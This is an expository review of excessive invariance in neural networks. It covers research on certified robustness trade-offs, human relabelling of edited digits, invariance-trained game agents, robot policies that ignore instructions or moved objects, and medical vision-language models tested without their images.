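Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated excessive invariance with a network that can run backwards. Most classifiers discard information, but this one turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers from which it can rebuild the picture exactly. The classifier's answer depends only on a few of those numbers, the logits, which are scores, one for each class.

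The researchers combined the logits from one picture with the rest of the network's output from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second but had exactly the same logits as the first. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all 1,000 probabilities were identical, so a tester who compared the probabilities as well as the decisions would still have seen no change.

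The network's first guess on ImageNet was wrong 29.5% of the time, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for three widely used networks. A standard network also failed in this way when the researchers adjusted one picture's pixels until the network gave it approximately the same scores as another picture.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that bears on it. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the label. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel.

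The proposed remedy is to train a second classifier to read the label from the ignored numbers, and to train the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the digit into the scores. In the same invertible design, it reduced the error on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

### When a guarantee reaches too far

Adversarial training is the standard defence against excessive sensitivity. An attack makes the most damaging change it can find to each training picture, within a size limit, and the network learns to give the original label. Certified defences prove that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer for a particular picture.

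Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that digit classifiers defended against small pixel changes were more prone than ordinary ones to keep the same answer when the digit itself changed. One simple defence turns each pixel fully black or fully white before classification. Small changes in brightness then rarely matter, but a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 can also vanish.

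Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a classifier provably gives the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of some input, but the true label changes at a smaller distance. The classifier is then wrong on some of the inputs the guarantee covers, even though the proof is sound.

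Suppose a machine decides how many stamps a letter needs. Letters up to 100 g need one stamp and heavier ones need two, but the machine was trained only on letters weighing 50 g or 250 g and set its threshold halfway between them, at 150 g. It classifies all those letters correctly, and its decision provably stays the same within 90 g of each weight. If someone adds 80 g of paper to a 50 g letter, the letter needs a second stamp, but the guarantee means that the machine will still assign only one.

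A guarantee of 40 g would not include any weight at which the unchanged answer is wrong, but a policy with a threshold of 200 g could also meet it. That policy would give one stamp to a 250 g letter that lost 60 g, when the letter still needed two. No single radius suits both the light and heavy letters, because the correct answer changes after 50 g for the light ones and 150 g for the heavy ones.

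For pictures, the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and separately added random noise of the same overall size to the original, which people could not see. Any radius large enough to protect against all noise of that size also covers the pineapple picture.

A better measure of distance would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to a given goldfinch picture than any picture of something else. The researchers prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could store one example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example.

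### Forty people relabel the digits

To test real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST, the collection behind Coloured MNIST. For each digit, a program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find a close match, then changed the original to look more like that match. One version of the program changed about 25 of the 784 pixels, while another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

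Forty people labelled the edited images. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's edits succeeded in 55 of 100 cases when it changed few pixels, 21 of 100 with the 0.3 limit and 37 of 100 with the 0.4 limit. The hand-made edits with the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time.

The researchers then took the edits that had changed people's answers and checked how often each classifier agreed with the new label.

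| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Limit of 0.3 | Limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All five robust classifiers in the study, including the two shown here, did worse than the ordinary one on every type of edit. Each column covers only a few dozen pictures, so small differences mean little. Some edits also exceeded what a defence was designed to resist, such as the 0.4 edits for the network trained with a limit of 0.3.

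The certified classifier is a clearer case. For 87% of the test digits, a proof guarantees that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can move its answer away from the original label. On the 100 edits the program made within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

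### Why accuracy gives no warning

All the classifiers in the table scored 99% on unaltered digits. Ordinary test sets contain few, if any, digits like the edited ones, just as the stamp machine never received a 130 g letter. A classifier can therefore rely on what Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature, which predicts the label in the dataset and is hard to alter but does not determine the label. Their example is the number of bright pixels, which predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8.

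In the formal model, the intended feature x₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1. In general x₂ is almost unrelated to the label, but the people who assembled the dataset left out unusual cases, so in the dataset the signs of x₁ and x₂ agree with probability at least 1 − α/2, where α is small.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ matches the original label at least that often, even if an attacker shifts both features by up to 0.99, because that is not enough to flip x₂. But a shift of just over 0.5 flips x₁, which changes the correct label. With α = 0.1, a benchmark that kept the original labels would give this classifier a robust accuracy of at least 95%. If the benchmark updated the labels after each shift, an attacker could make the classifier wrong on every input.

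### From digits to photographs

In 2020, researchers could study this conflict properly only on digits, because no photograph classifier resisted more than very small changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to appear elsewhere as defences improved. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a simple mathematical model to offer a reason: attacks on a robust classifier have to alter features closely tied to the true label, whereas those on an ordinary classifier can exploit features that people ignore.

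Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the conflict on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under the usual limit that no pixel changes by more than 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Their best model classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked pictures correctly. Three people and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 it got wrong and found that 727 no longer recognizably showed the labelled object. In 39% of those 727, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

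The benchmark counts all 727 as the model's errors, so a model would need excessive invariance to get a perfect score. The exact number is uncertain because all three people were members of the research team.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied image changes larger than those that defences cover. Their search starts with a photograph of, say, a goose and moves towards one of a terrier, mostly in directions that leave the network's confidence in "goose" unchanged. It ends with a picture that people see as a terrier but the network still confidently labels a goose. This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

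They also blended each starting picture with pairs of these end pictures and measured the network's average confidence in the original class. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 in the ResNet-50 network but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 in DeiT-S, where the end pictures also kept more visible traces of the starting picture. Adversarial training therefore doesn't increase excessive invariance in every network or by every measure.

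*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated pictures that differ greatly but that a network treats as similar, and found that those from robust networks were, on average, easier to interpret than those from a standard network. A robust network may therefore ignore more of what it should overall, yet still miss a relevant change.

### Genuine and apparent invariance

Even when a change really is irrelevant, networks can ignore it for different reasons. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained small networks to recognize digits in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. (They left out 9, which looks like a 6 upside down.) They compared three methods:

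- Weight tying builds the invariance into the network, which processes all four orientations with the same weights and pools the results.
- Data augmentation simply adds rotated digits to the training data.
- An invariance penalty, used together with augmentation, punishes differences between the logits for a digit and for its rotated copies.

They also used three measures of invariance. The first is the shift in the output probabilities when a digit rotates. The second is the shift in the logits, which is stricter because adding the same number to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. For the third, they made a saliency map for each orientation, rotated the maps back to a common position and compared them. A similarity of 1 means the same parts of the digit matter in every orientation.

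| Method | Accuracy | Shift in probabilities | Shift in logits | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight tying | 94.6% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Data augmentation | 94.0% | 0.3 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Invariance penalty | 87.9% | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained with augmentation was almost as accurate as the one with weight tying, but its low saliency similarity suggests that it learned separate features for each orientation. Its invariance also deteriorated quickly when the researchers blended the digits with pictures of clothing, while the other two networks' invariance held up.

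The penalty produced nearly the same invariance scores as weight tying, but lowered accuracy by almost seven points. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this to a general loss of sensitivity. They found that a network's strongest response to any small change in its input was considerably weaker with the penalty than with augmentation alone. A network can make its scores for two orientations more similar by reacting less to everything, including differences between digits.

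Their proof for linear networks supports only part of this explanation. It shows that the penalty cannot increase the strongest response. In the case they analyse, the penalty removes the response to the difference between a picture and its rotated copy but does not affect the response to unrelated changes. The evidence for a general loss therefore comes from the measurements.

### Distorted values behind a steady action

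Many game agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best ones afterwards. Training for local invariance penalizes the agent if a small change in what it observes could give a different action the highest value. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows that this training can distort the estimated values even when the agent still chooses correctly.

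In one of Korkmaz's examples, two states are a distance of 1 apart, and the estimated values change linearly between them. Suppose the agent's action must stay the same under any change of up to 0.05.

| | State 1, action A | State 1, action B | State 2, action A | State 2, action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.005 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Values that keep the action fixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

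With the true values, the agent switches from A to B after moving only 0.024 from state 1 towards state 2. The altered values delay the switch until it has moved a third of the way, which meets the requirement. The agent still prefers the right action in both states, but it overestimates the value of A in state 1 by a factor of 160. Choosing B in that state would have reduced its reward by just 0.005.

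Korkmaz also compared agents on three Atari games, forcing them in some states to take the action they ranked second or last. The table shows the resulting loss of score, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the largest possible loss), averaged over different shares of affected states.

| Game | Ordinary agent, second | Ordinary agent, last | Invariance-trained agent, second | Invariance-trained agent, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
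| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the invariance-trained agents, the second-ranked action did more harm than the last-ranked one in all three games. The ordinary agents ranked the two correctly, though the difference in Freeway was small. Both kinds of agent earned similar rewards in normal play, where only the top-ranked action matters. The wrong ranking would matter if the top-ranked action were unavailable, or if someone used the action values to judge how harmful a mistake would be. Korkmaz concludes that such training destroys an ability to reason about alternatives, but three games are not enough evidence to establish that.

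### Can better-chosen changes avoid the conflict?

Some researchers reply that the problem is the set of changes rather than invariance itself. A classifier required to keep its answer only under irrelevant changes can still react to relevant ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial changes to exclude any that alter the true label. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual definition of robust error wrongly requires local invariance. They replace it with local equivariance, which lets the output vary with the input, and their models ranked among the best on a standard robustness leaderboard. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) similarly encourages a model's internal response to change with the perturbation.

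For agents, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) considers only nearby states that share the same best action. It argues that small perturbations usually keep the state within this set, with exceptions mainly near points where the best action switches. But those are the points where an agent most needs to notice a small change. In Korkmaz's experiments, a 2024 method with a similar aim also produced less accurate action values than an ordinary agent's.

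The reply is right as a matter of definition, but applying it requires knowing the true label of each altered input. People can supply some of that knowledge. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) uses maps of the regions that annotators consider important and leaves those regions unaltered during adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose, and the networks stayed highly robust. But the digit classifiers were also accurate on ordinary pictures, so this result doesn't show that the networks react to relevant changes.

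Tramèr and colleagues also trained robust classifiers on rotated and shifted digits. These classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. Even networks trained with a cautious radius, below 0.1, missed relevant edits more often than an ordinary network did. Those edits were much larger than the radius, so the invariance had spread beyond the changes used in training.

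Graph problems allow a stricter test, because a computer can work out the correct answer after every edit. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. Networks that process graphs can be too invariant even without special training, as *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found for standard designs, though changes to the design and training reduced the problem. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) measures how much of a network's apparent robustness is excessive:

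excess = 1 − (robustness to changes that preserve the true label) / (total measured robustness)

An excess of 0.2 means that a fifth of the measured robustness consists of keeping an answer that should have changed.

*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tests whether invariance training has drawbacks for networks that label the edges of a graph. The training teaches the networks to keep their labels when an addition to the graph leaves the correct labels unchanged. In one design, the share of these additions that altered a label fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training objective. Performance on unedited graphs stayed almost perfect.

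But the networks also became less responsive to additions that did change the correct labels. A second design, a message-passing network, also became less responsive to these additions, and its errors fell by much less. The conflict can therefore remain even when researchers know exactly which changes are harmless. When the researchers edited only the original part of the graph, the networks appeared to have kept their sensitivity, so that test alone would not have revealed the loss.

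## Robot arms that ignore the instruction or the object

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text and can find a named object in a picture. They then train it to imitate demonstrations of a robot carrying out instructions. The policy has to combine the instruction, which names the object to fetch, with the images, which show where it is.

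Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A typical task is to pick up a can of alphabet soup and put it in a basket while other groceries stand nearby. The benchmark has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many models now succeed in more than 90% of attempts, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are almost the same as the training tasks. The instruction, the objects and the background are identical, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. Any shortcut that worked in training will therefore work in the test.

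### Why did rewording do so little harm?

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed LIBERO's tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. Moving the outside camera lowered the success rate of one leading model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1% to 59.7%, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it to 37.2%. Rewording the instruction lowered it only to 81.5%. On average, rewording lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 percentage points, less than any other change except a new background. But it lowered the older OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 26.8%.

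Some of the new wordings were obscure, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for why OpenVLA-OFT handled them. It might have good language ability, it might match a few keywords, or it might ignore the instruction and work out the task from the scene. They thought keyword matching was unlikely because replacing the keywords barely reduced performance. To decide between the other two, they tested the model with a blank instruction, and then with one that named a different object in the same scene.

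| | Keywords replaced | Blank instruction | Different object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good language ability | Succeeds | Has to guess | Fetches the new object |
| Keyword matching | Usually fails | Has to guess | Fetches the new object |
| Ignoring the instruction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fetches the old object |

OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object.

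The second test is more convincing. A policy that understands language could still succeed with a blank instruction by guessing the usual task from a familiar scene, but it should follow a new instruction. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models tend to ignore language completely is too broad. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse on the Long suite without instructions, and OpenVLA's score fell 50 points when the instructions were reworded, which could not have happened if it ignored them.

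Training data can make the instruction almost unnecessary. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never saw instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. If each scene nearly always comes with the same task, a model can learn what to do from the images alone.

### Distractors and moved targets

Fei and colleagues also tested whether the models were identifying the right object. When they first added unfamiliar objects to the scene, the success rates of five models fell only slightly. But success dropped sharply when they changed the target's position and orientation. The first result does not by itself show that those models could pick out the target among distractors, because an arm that always reaches for the same spot would also pass that test if no distractor were placed there.

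The arms did use their cameras, since success fell almost to zero with every image blacked out. When the researchers blacked out only the outside view and kept the view from the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Those models could apparently use the close-up view to adjust a grasp, which is easier than finding an object anywhere on the table.

Zhou and colleagues found the same reliance on position in tests with a bottle of salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

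They call the models' steadiness under reworded instructions and altered objects "illusory robustness" because they attribute it largely to overfitting. The same models nearly always failed when objects changed places. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, was an exception, succeeding in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite with moved objects, while OpenVLA and the earlier π0 never succeeded. These arms fail much like the CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin.

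### Responding to words without following them

Some models do respond to the instruction, but in the wrong way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which instructions identified the target by either location or colour. GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time the instruction gave a location, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the model was clearly responding to the colour words. It had learned, for example, to move down whenever the instruction said "red", wherever the red object was.

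Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined what π0.5 does when it fails. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials and compared the arm's movements with those in the training demonstrations. The arm carried out the original task in 52% of the trials and another task from its training data in 15%. It did or nearly did what the change required in 27%. Its movements had no recognizable purpose in only 4%.

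In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them by 10 cm. Each time, the arm followed the shifted object that now stood roughly where the target used to be, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates either. A tester who only shifted the target by 10 cm would have seen the arm follow it and might have concluded that the policy was tracking the named object.

### Telling two shortcuts apart

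An arm may return to an object's old location because either the scene or the instruction is familiar. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut. They used two different changes to tell them apart.

Suppose the soup was always at place A in its training demonstrations, and the butter was always at place B in its own. The first change swaps the soup with another object but keeps the instruction to get the soup. An arm that follows the scene will go to A because it always went there in this scene. An arm that follows the instruction will also go to A because it learned to go there for soup. This change can show that the arm isn't finding the soup, but not which shortcut it is using.

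The second change keeps the soup's scene but changes the instruction to request the butter, which in this scene is at a third place, C. An arm using the scene shortcut will go to A, one using the instruction shortcut will go to B, and one that finds the butter will go to C. Zhang and colleagues tried both changes on six models in five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed.

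| Model | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: closed at the place for the scene's usual task | New request: closed at the requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
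| π0.5 | 61% | 21% | 18% | 79% |

Five of the models look nearly the same when objects are moved. Changing the request shows that three of them follow the scene and two follow the instruction. π0.5 also mostly follows the instruction, but it sometimes reaches a moved object. When the request changed, it closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 attempts.

These results help reconcile the earlier findings. OpenVLA-OFT, which Fei and colleagues found made very little use of language, never responded to the new request here. The π models responded by going to a memorized location. Both kinds of model need training or correction, but making a policy more sensitive to its instructions could make the instruction shortcut worse.

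### Cutting the pathways

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside π0.5 to find out whether it could still locate a moved object. The network divides its input into small pieces called tokens. Some represent patches of the camera images, some represent words, and others become the arm's movements. A mechanism called attention determines how much information each token takes from the others.

In π0.5, attention from the words for an object to that object's new location was about 6.4 times as strong as attention to an average part of the image, compared with 0.8 times in π0. So π0.5 seems to locate the moved object, yet its arm mostly goes to the old place. Because attention alone doesn't show that the information affects the movement, the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the action.

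- In the grounding pathway, image tokens take in the instruction, and action tokens then read the image tokens. This route can link the word "soup" to the patches that show the soup.
- In the direct pathway, action tokens read the instruction without going through the image tokens.

If the network finds the object but doesn't use that information, blocking the grounding pathway should have no effect. If the network does use the information, blocking that pathway should make the arm reach fewer moved objects. If the direct pathway is pulling the arm towards the object's old position, blocking the direct pathway should let the arm reach more moved objects. The table gives the results from 200 attempts with moved objects in each condition.

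| | Nothing blocked | Grounding pathway blocked | Direct pathway blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closed on the moved object | 29 | 0 | 64 |
| Gripper closed at the old place | 119 | 112 | 61 |
| Task completed | 15 | 5 | 81 |

The first row uses a strict count that leaves out two of the five tasks, because in those tasks the object had moved to a place where the arm might have gone out of habit. The last column therefore has more completed tasks than reaches. With both pathways blocked, the arm reached the moved object only 4 times, so the improvement from blocking the direct pathway depended on the grounding pathway.

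In familiar scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 attempts in a separate run with the grounding pathway blocked instead. When the object is in its usual place, either pathway alone is usually enough to guide the arm to it.

When two cues lead to the same action, each can therefore hide the other's effect. A researcher who blocked the direct pathway only in familiar scenes would have concluded that it hardly mattered, as an earlier study of the original LIBERO tasks seemed to show. The direct pathway's effect appears only when the object moves and the two pathways send the arm to different places. Tests that change the input have the same problem, because removing one cue leaves the other to produce the same action.

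To test what the direct pathway carries, Zhang and colleagues blocked the grounding pathway in scenes where the task was to fetch orange juice, and gave the direct pathway the instruction for a different object. The gripper closed at the place where that object had been during training in all 50 attempts. It did so in 30 attempts when neither pathway received any instruction, which suggests that the scene alone often led the arm there and the instruction made this more likely.

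Chen and colleagues obtained similar evidence by replacing π0.5's internal summary of the images and instruction with one from another task. The arm then ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, which never happened without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also deprived it of current images. With GR00T-N1.7, the same replacement brought the arm nearer to the other task's object in 121 of 200 attempts.

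The pathways are not perfectly separated. Image tokens could also carry a shortcut, and the words that the action tokens attend to already contain information from the image. Blocking the direct pathway also made no difference to π0, which went to the old place in 198 of 200 attempts. That model apparently had no working link between the name and the object for the block to uncover.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

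Zhang and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a correction for π0.5 that requires no further training. The model produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. Let v be the adjustment at one step. The contribution of each pathway is the difference that blocking it makes:

g = v − v(grounding pathway blocked)

d = v − v(direct pathway blocked)

The corrected adjustment is then

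v + 5g − d

This amplifies the effect of the grounding pathway and removes that of the direct pathway. (For g, the researchers block only the link between the outside camera's image and the words that name objects.)

Suppose, to simplify, that v is a single number, positive for a movement towards the soup's new location and negative for one towards its old location. Suppose also that v is −1.0, but would be −1.5 without the grounding pathway and +0.2 without the direct one. Then g is −1.0 − (−1.5) = 0.5, and d is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. The corrected adjustment is −1.0 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 2.7, so the arm moves towards the soup's new location.

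*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced an earlier correction for models that carry out a scene's usual task when the instruction asks for another. It amplifies the effect of the whole instruction by enlarging the difference between the model's output with and without the instruction. In the simplified example, the two pathways together contribute 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so amplifying them would push the arm further towards the old location. This seems to have happened with the alphabet soup. When Zhang and colleagues applied the earlier method to π0.5, the arm reached the moved soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21.

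The researchers' own correction did much better. In the Object suite with moved objects, it raised the share of attempts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share that completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen the numbers 5 and 1 using some of the same tasks and starting positions as the moved-object tests. In attempts where both the task and the starting position were new, the correction still raised the share that reached the target from 18.2% to 42.5%.

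The arm still failed to reach nearly half of the moved objects, and the gains varied by object. It reached the milk in 46 of 50 attempts, up from none. Results for the barbecue sauce did not improve, because the model's attention did not single out the right bottle when processing the name, and the correction can only strengthen an existing link between a name and an object. Applying the correction to π0 produced only 6 reaches in 500 attempts and no completed tasks.

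Distance was another difficulty. When the researchers moved objects in the Goal suite by more than 30 cm, the correction increased the share of objects the arm reached from 24% to 50%, but task success rose only from 6% to 13%. They also tried pushing the arm in the true direction of the object, which a real robot would not know. The arm then reached 81% of the objects but completed only 18% of the tasks, so finding the object was not the only problem. All these experiments used one type of simulated arm.

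### Training that makes the shortcut fail

A more familiar remedy is to vary the training data. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds, wordings and distractors. Overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the extra demonstrations did not include moved targets, and most of the changes in the test should not affect which object the arm picks up. The higher score is therefore weak evidence about whether the arm would follow a new request.

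Chen and colleagues instead added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements. They mirrored or shifted LIBERO's scenes, transformed the arm's path to match, and kept the demonstrations that still succeeded. They also trained the network on each original and its altered version in the same update. For π0.5, average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. With changed requests it rose only from 21% to 28%, which makes sense because most of the new data changed the positions of objects rather than the request. GR00T-N1.7 gained less on some tasks. Its success on the Object suite with swapped objects rose from 0% to at most 7%.

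The first attempt at altering the Object scenes reduced the network's success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the correct movement was hard to predict from the image. The training data therefore needs both varied actions and images that make clear which action is correct.

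Chen and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations for each policy. The standard policy, trained on only one layout, succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with reworded instructions but in only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions. A policy trained with four layouts and paired updates succeeded in all 20 trials with reworded instructions and in 35 of 40 with objects in new positions. If the researchers had tested only reworded instructions, the two policies would have looked almost equally good.

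A third remedy targets visual shortcuts. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two groups of tasks, one always filmed from the left and the other always from the right, then swapped the camera views. Their standard policy never completed the requested task and often performed one that had been filmed from that view in training. Their method trains a policy to predict features of upcoming frames that stay the same when the camera or background changes. It raised success to 58% and cut a measure of reliance on the view from 0.73 to 0.05. They reported this result for their own model and did not test it on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions or moved objects.

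In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first train the part of the network that produces movements on images without instructions, then add language. They argue that this part otherwise starts from random settings and quickly picks up visual shortcuts, because a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction. Their model averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed requests, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 0% for OpenVLA and π0.

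Other tests of this method were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached the right object more often than π0.5 when given a new request (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often when an object had moved (54.9% against 62.6%). The baseline scores also vary between papers. For changed requests in the Spatial suite, Xu and colleagues report 1% success for π0.5, whereas Chen and colleagues report 53% and Zhang and colleagues 54.8%. Chen and colleagues had corrected how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the models, which may explain the difference. If so, some of the lowest published scores for changed requests may be partly due to a fault in the benchmark's software.

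In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container. They changed the training data by inserting distractors into the wrist camera's images, writing more detailed instructions, and adding pieces of random or failed attempts labeled with what the arm was actually doing. These changes raised success on 50 new layouts from 42% to 84%. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%, because the new demonstrations contained the same shortcuts as the old ones.

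One of those shortcuts used the robot's own movements as the cue to lift. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so a policy can learn to lift whether or not it is holding anything. The standard policy lifted after 82% of empty grasps, and the new one after 24%. Both still lifted more than 90% of the time when they held the object, so a general drop in lifting does not explain the difference.

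Liu and colleagues also propose a score, GroundFscore, that combines the two kinds of test. Let R be how much the planned movement changes when it should stay the same, and S the fraction of the required change that the policy makes when a different movement becomes correct. The score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0 even though it is perfectly steady. A policy with R = 0.1 and S = 0.2 scores 0.33, below the 0.55 that a plain average of 0.9 and 0.2 would give.

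Across 36 trained policies, a higher GroundFscore went with a lower rate of shortcut failures on the robot. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for steadiness alone and 0.31 for task success. Steadiness alone ranked a policy without a wrist camera above the standard one. The policy without the camera went for a distractor in 12% of trials, compared with 68% for the standard policy, but it picked the requested object in only 48% of trials, compared with 88%.

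## Medical image questions answered without the image

A removal test takes away the evidence an answer should depend on and checks whether the answer stays the same. Researchers have tested robot arms this way by giving them blank instructions. For medical questions, researchers delete the X-ray or photograph, keep the text, and ask a vision-language model to answer.

If a model still answers correctly after the image is removed, that answer must have come from something other than the image. But this doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them, because the question's text may be enough to suggest the answer. Suppose a question describes a child with a barking cough and shows an X-ray of the throat. A doctor could suggest croup from the cough alone and would still look at the X-ray.

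### Questions that need the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA, another medical journal. Clinicians who rated the two sets found that most of the JAMA questions could be solved from the text.

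The researchers then selected 175 of the New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. Many of these simply ask for the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | 58.9% |
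| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 46.3% |

GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to choose an answer. Refusing is a sensible response to a question about a missing image, but the scoring counts it as an error. The score therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-4o relies on images.

The other models seem to have used the answer options. As the researchers replaced more of the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell steadily, reaching 20.0% when all four had been replaced. With the image, the same replacements raised its accuracy to 90.9%. Some of these questions may have been in GPT-5's training data, since many are public, or the original wrong options may have made the right one easier to guess.

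Lucky guesses also inflate the share of accuracy that a model keeps without the image. GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy, but only 38% if we first subtract the 20% that guessing would earn from its scores with and without the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies this correction to a small model on two general benchmarks. The share of accuracy the model kept without images fell from 83% to 27% on one benchmark and from 85% to 66% on the other.

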